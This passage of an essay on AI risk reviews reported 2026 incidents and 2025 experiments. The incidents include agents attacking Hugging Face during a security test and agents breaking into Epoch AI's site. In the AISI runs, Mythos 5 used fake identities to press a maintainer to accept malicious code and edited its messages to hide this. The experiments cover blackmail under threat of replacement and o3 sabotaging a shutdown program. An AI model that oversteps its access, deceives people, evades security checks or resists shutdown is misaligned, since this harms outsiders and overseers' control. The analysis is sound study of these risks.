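Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed to the group that it email a researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

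Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o showed that a language model can tell what people would object to. The agents in July could tell too, and most of them went ahead anyway. They had some concern for outsiders, but too little to outweigh a test score. That is discouraging for Christiano's hope that a slight concern for people would protect us, because the agents had very little to lose by leaving Hugging Face alone.

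None of the agents told a human what was going on. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. We asked earlier whether people could rely on informers among a million copies of an AI. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one in 100 chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all would stay silent would be about six in a million. But if each agent's chance were one in 1,000, all 1,200 would stay silent 30% of the time, and a million such agents would still produce about 1,000 reports. So this silence shows that people can't count on informers in a group of this size, but it doesn't show that informers would be useless in a much larger plot.

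The agents also showed surprisingly little attachment to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, to give the others information. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing time left and sometimes pressed them hard to volunteer. One agent with plenty of time left worried about giving up its chance, but agreed after others urged it to "sacrifice".

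The volunteers don't look like machines fighting to stay alive, but their behavior is less reassuring than it seems. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict that an AI will cling to survival once its own task is hopeless, especially if it also wants the group to succeed. A group whose members will sacrifice themselves for the rest would also be harder to divide than one in which each copy wants computing time for itself.

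We can learn only so much from these records. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They did not study how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They found that agents often tried to get past automatic security checks and seldom tried to hide from people, but they could not rule out deception that their searches missed.

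### Fake identities in a British test

On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. It had been testing seven models on a computer security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

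In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into publicly used free software. It created false identities and used them to press one of the software's maintainers to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions led to real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

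Mythos 5 acted in this way in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. Most of these actions came from one agent's long effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had switched off the developers' security filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI could not be sure whether the agents thought the people were real.

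AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the challenge. A mistake in some of the instructions had led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

The maintainers were obstacles to the agent because they could refuse the code. According to the comparable-power argument, this kind of conflict should fade as AI becomes more powerful. An AI that could change the software without anyone's approval would have no reason to deceive the maintainers. But it would also have no need to listen to them, and the people who use the software would be no safer.

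### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some of the year's incidents, testers had told the models they were in a simulation when a route to the real internet was open. An AI in that position might do damage without knowing that there was anyone to harm. Knowing the truth might stop it, but would not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

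In October, about 40 AI agents searched Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and posed as members of staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian. The research company Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. The agents' persistence is unsurprising given their instructions, but it is more telling that they overstepped so often without being ordered to.

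Some cases have a less obvious purpose. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist hidden malicious instructions. If so, the behaviour came from efforts to make AI safer in one respect, rather than from rivalry or the pursuit of a task.

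### Threats of replacement and shutdown

Most of these incidents reveal little about how AI responds to a threat, because nobody had threatened the agents. Anthropic tested this directly in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), giving 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

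Anthropic varied the scenario to find the cause. The planned replacement alone led some models to blackmail, even when the new model would pursue the same goal. Some also acted against the company when its goals had changed but the company had no plan to replace the models. With neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved.

The experiment can be criticised as contrived. Anthropic acknowledged that it had placed the secret next to the threat and closed off most of the gentler ways to respond, and it knew of no similar behaviour in ordinary use at the time. A model might reasonably have taken the affair as a hint about how the story was meant to continue. Yet Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is hard to reconcile with the idea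 that it was only playing along, though a model's statements about what it believes may not be reliable.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave OpenAI's o3 easy mathematics problems and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down before it could finish. o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade's instructions also asked it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

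Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the model both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, and the interference stopped. Palisade later tested more models with clearer wording and reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some still interfered, in one setup up to 97% of the time.

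The criticism is a good reason not to describe o3 as afraid of death, but a weaker reason to think the behaviour is harmless. An AI that blocks a shutdown to finish its sums, as Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would, is just as hard to switch off as one that values its own existence. The useful finding is that a clear order can remove the resistance in some models, though it may not do so in an AI with stronger reasons to continue.

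### Does control provoke conflict?

The experiments on replacement and shutdown fit fairly well with the earlier suggestion that people provoke conflict with AI by trying to control it, but most of the incidents outside the laboratory do not.

| Case | What the AI was pursuing | Had people threatened to stop or replace it? | Whom it acted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A pass in a security test | No sign of it before the attack | A company with no part in the test |
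| AISI's runs | The solution to a security challenge | No sign of it | Software maintainers and others |
| Epoch AI's website | Answers that did not exist | No, though people blocked its access | The site's owners |
| Anthropic's email scenario | A business goal, and perhaps its own survival | Yes, in the version with the highest rates | A fictional executive |
| Palisade's shutdown test | The rest of its mathematics problems | Yes | Nobody, beyond disobeying its operators |

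OpenAI's agents broke out because OpenAI had kept them off the internet, which could support the view that control is to blame. AISI's agents had open access to the internet and so had no need to escape, but some of them still used it to deceive strangers. In both cases the restrictions mattered because they blocked a task, and the people who could refuse to approve some code mattered for the same reason.

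The agents also did not keep going in July by overpowering anyone who tried to stop them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and decided that they did not need to end it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this was one of several warnings the company failed to act on. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, some assumed that the service was busy and waited for it to come back. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this, so we can't tell from their account whether the agents there resisted OpenAI's attempts to remove them.

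All these systems depended on computers that people could switch off, and most had goals that lasted only as long as a test. We can learn almost nothing from them about what a superintelligence would want, or whether it would have any use for our land and electricity. They are better evidence against the narrower claim that an AI needs a quarrel with people before it will harm them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such quarrel, and did so because of a check that OpenAI wasn't running.
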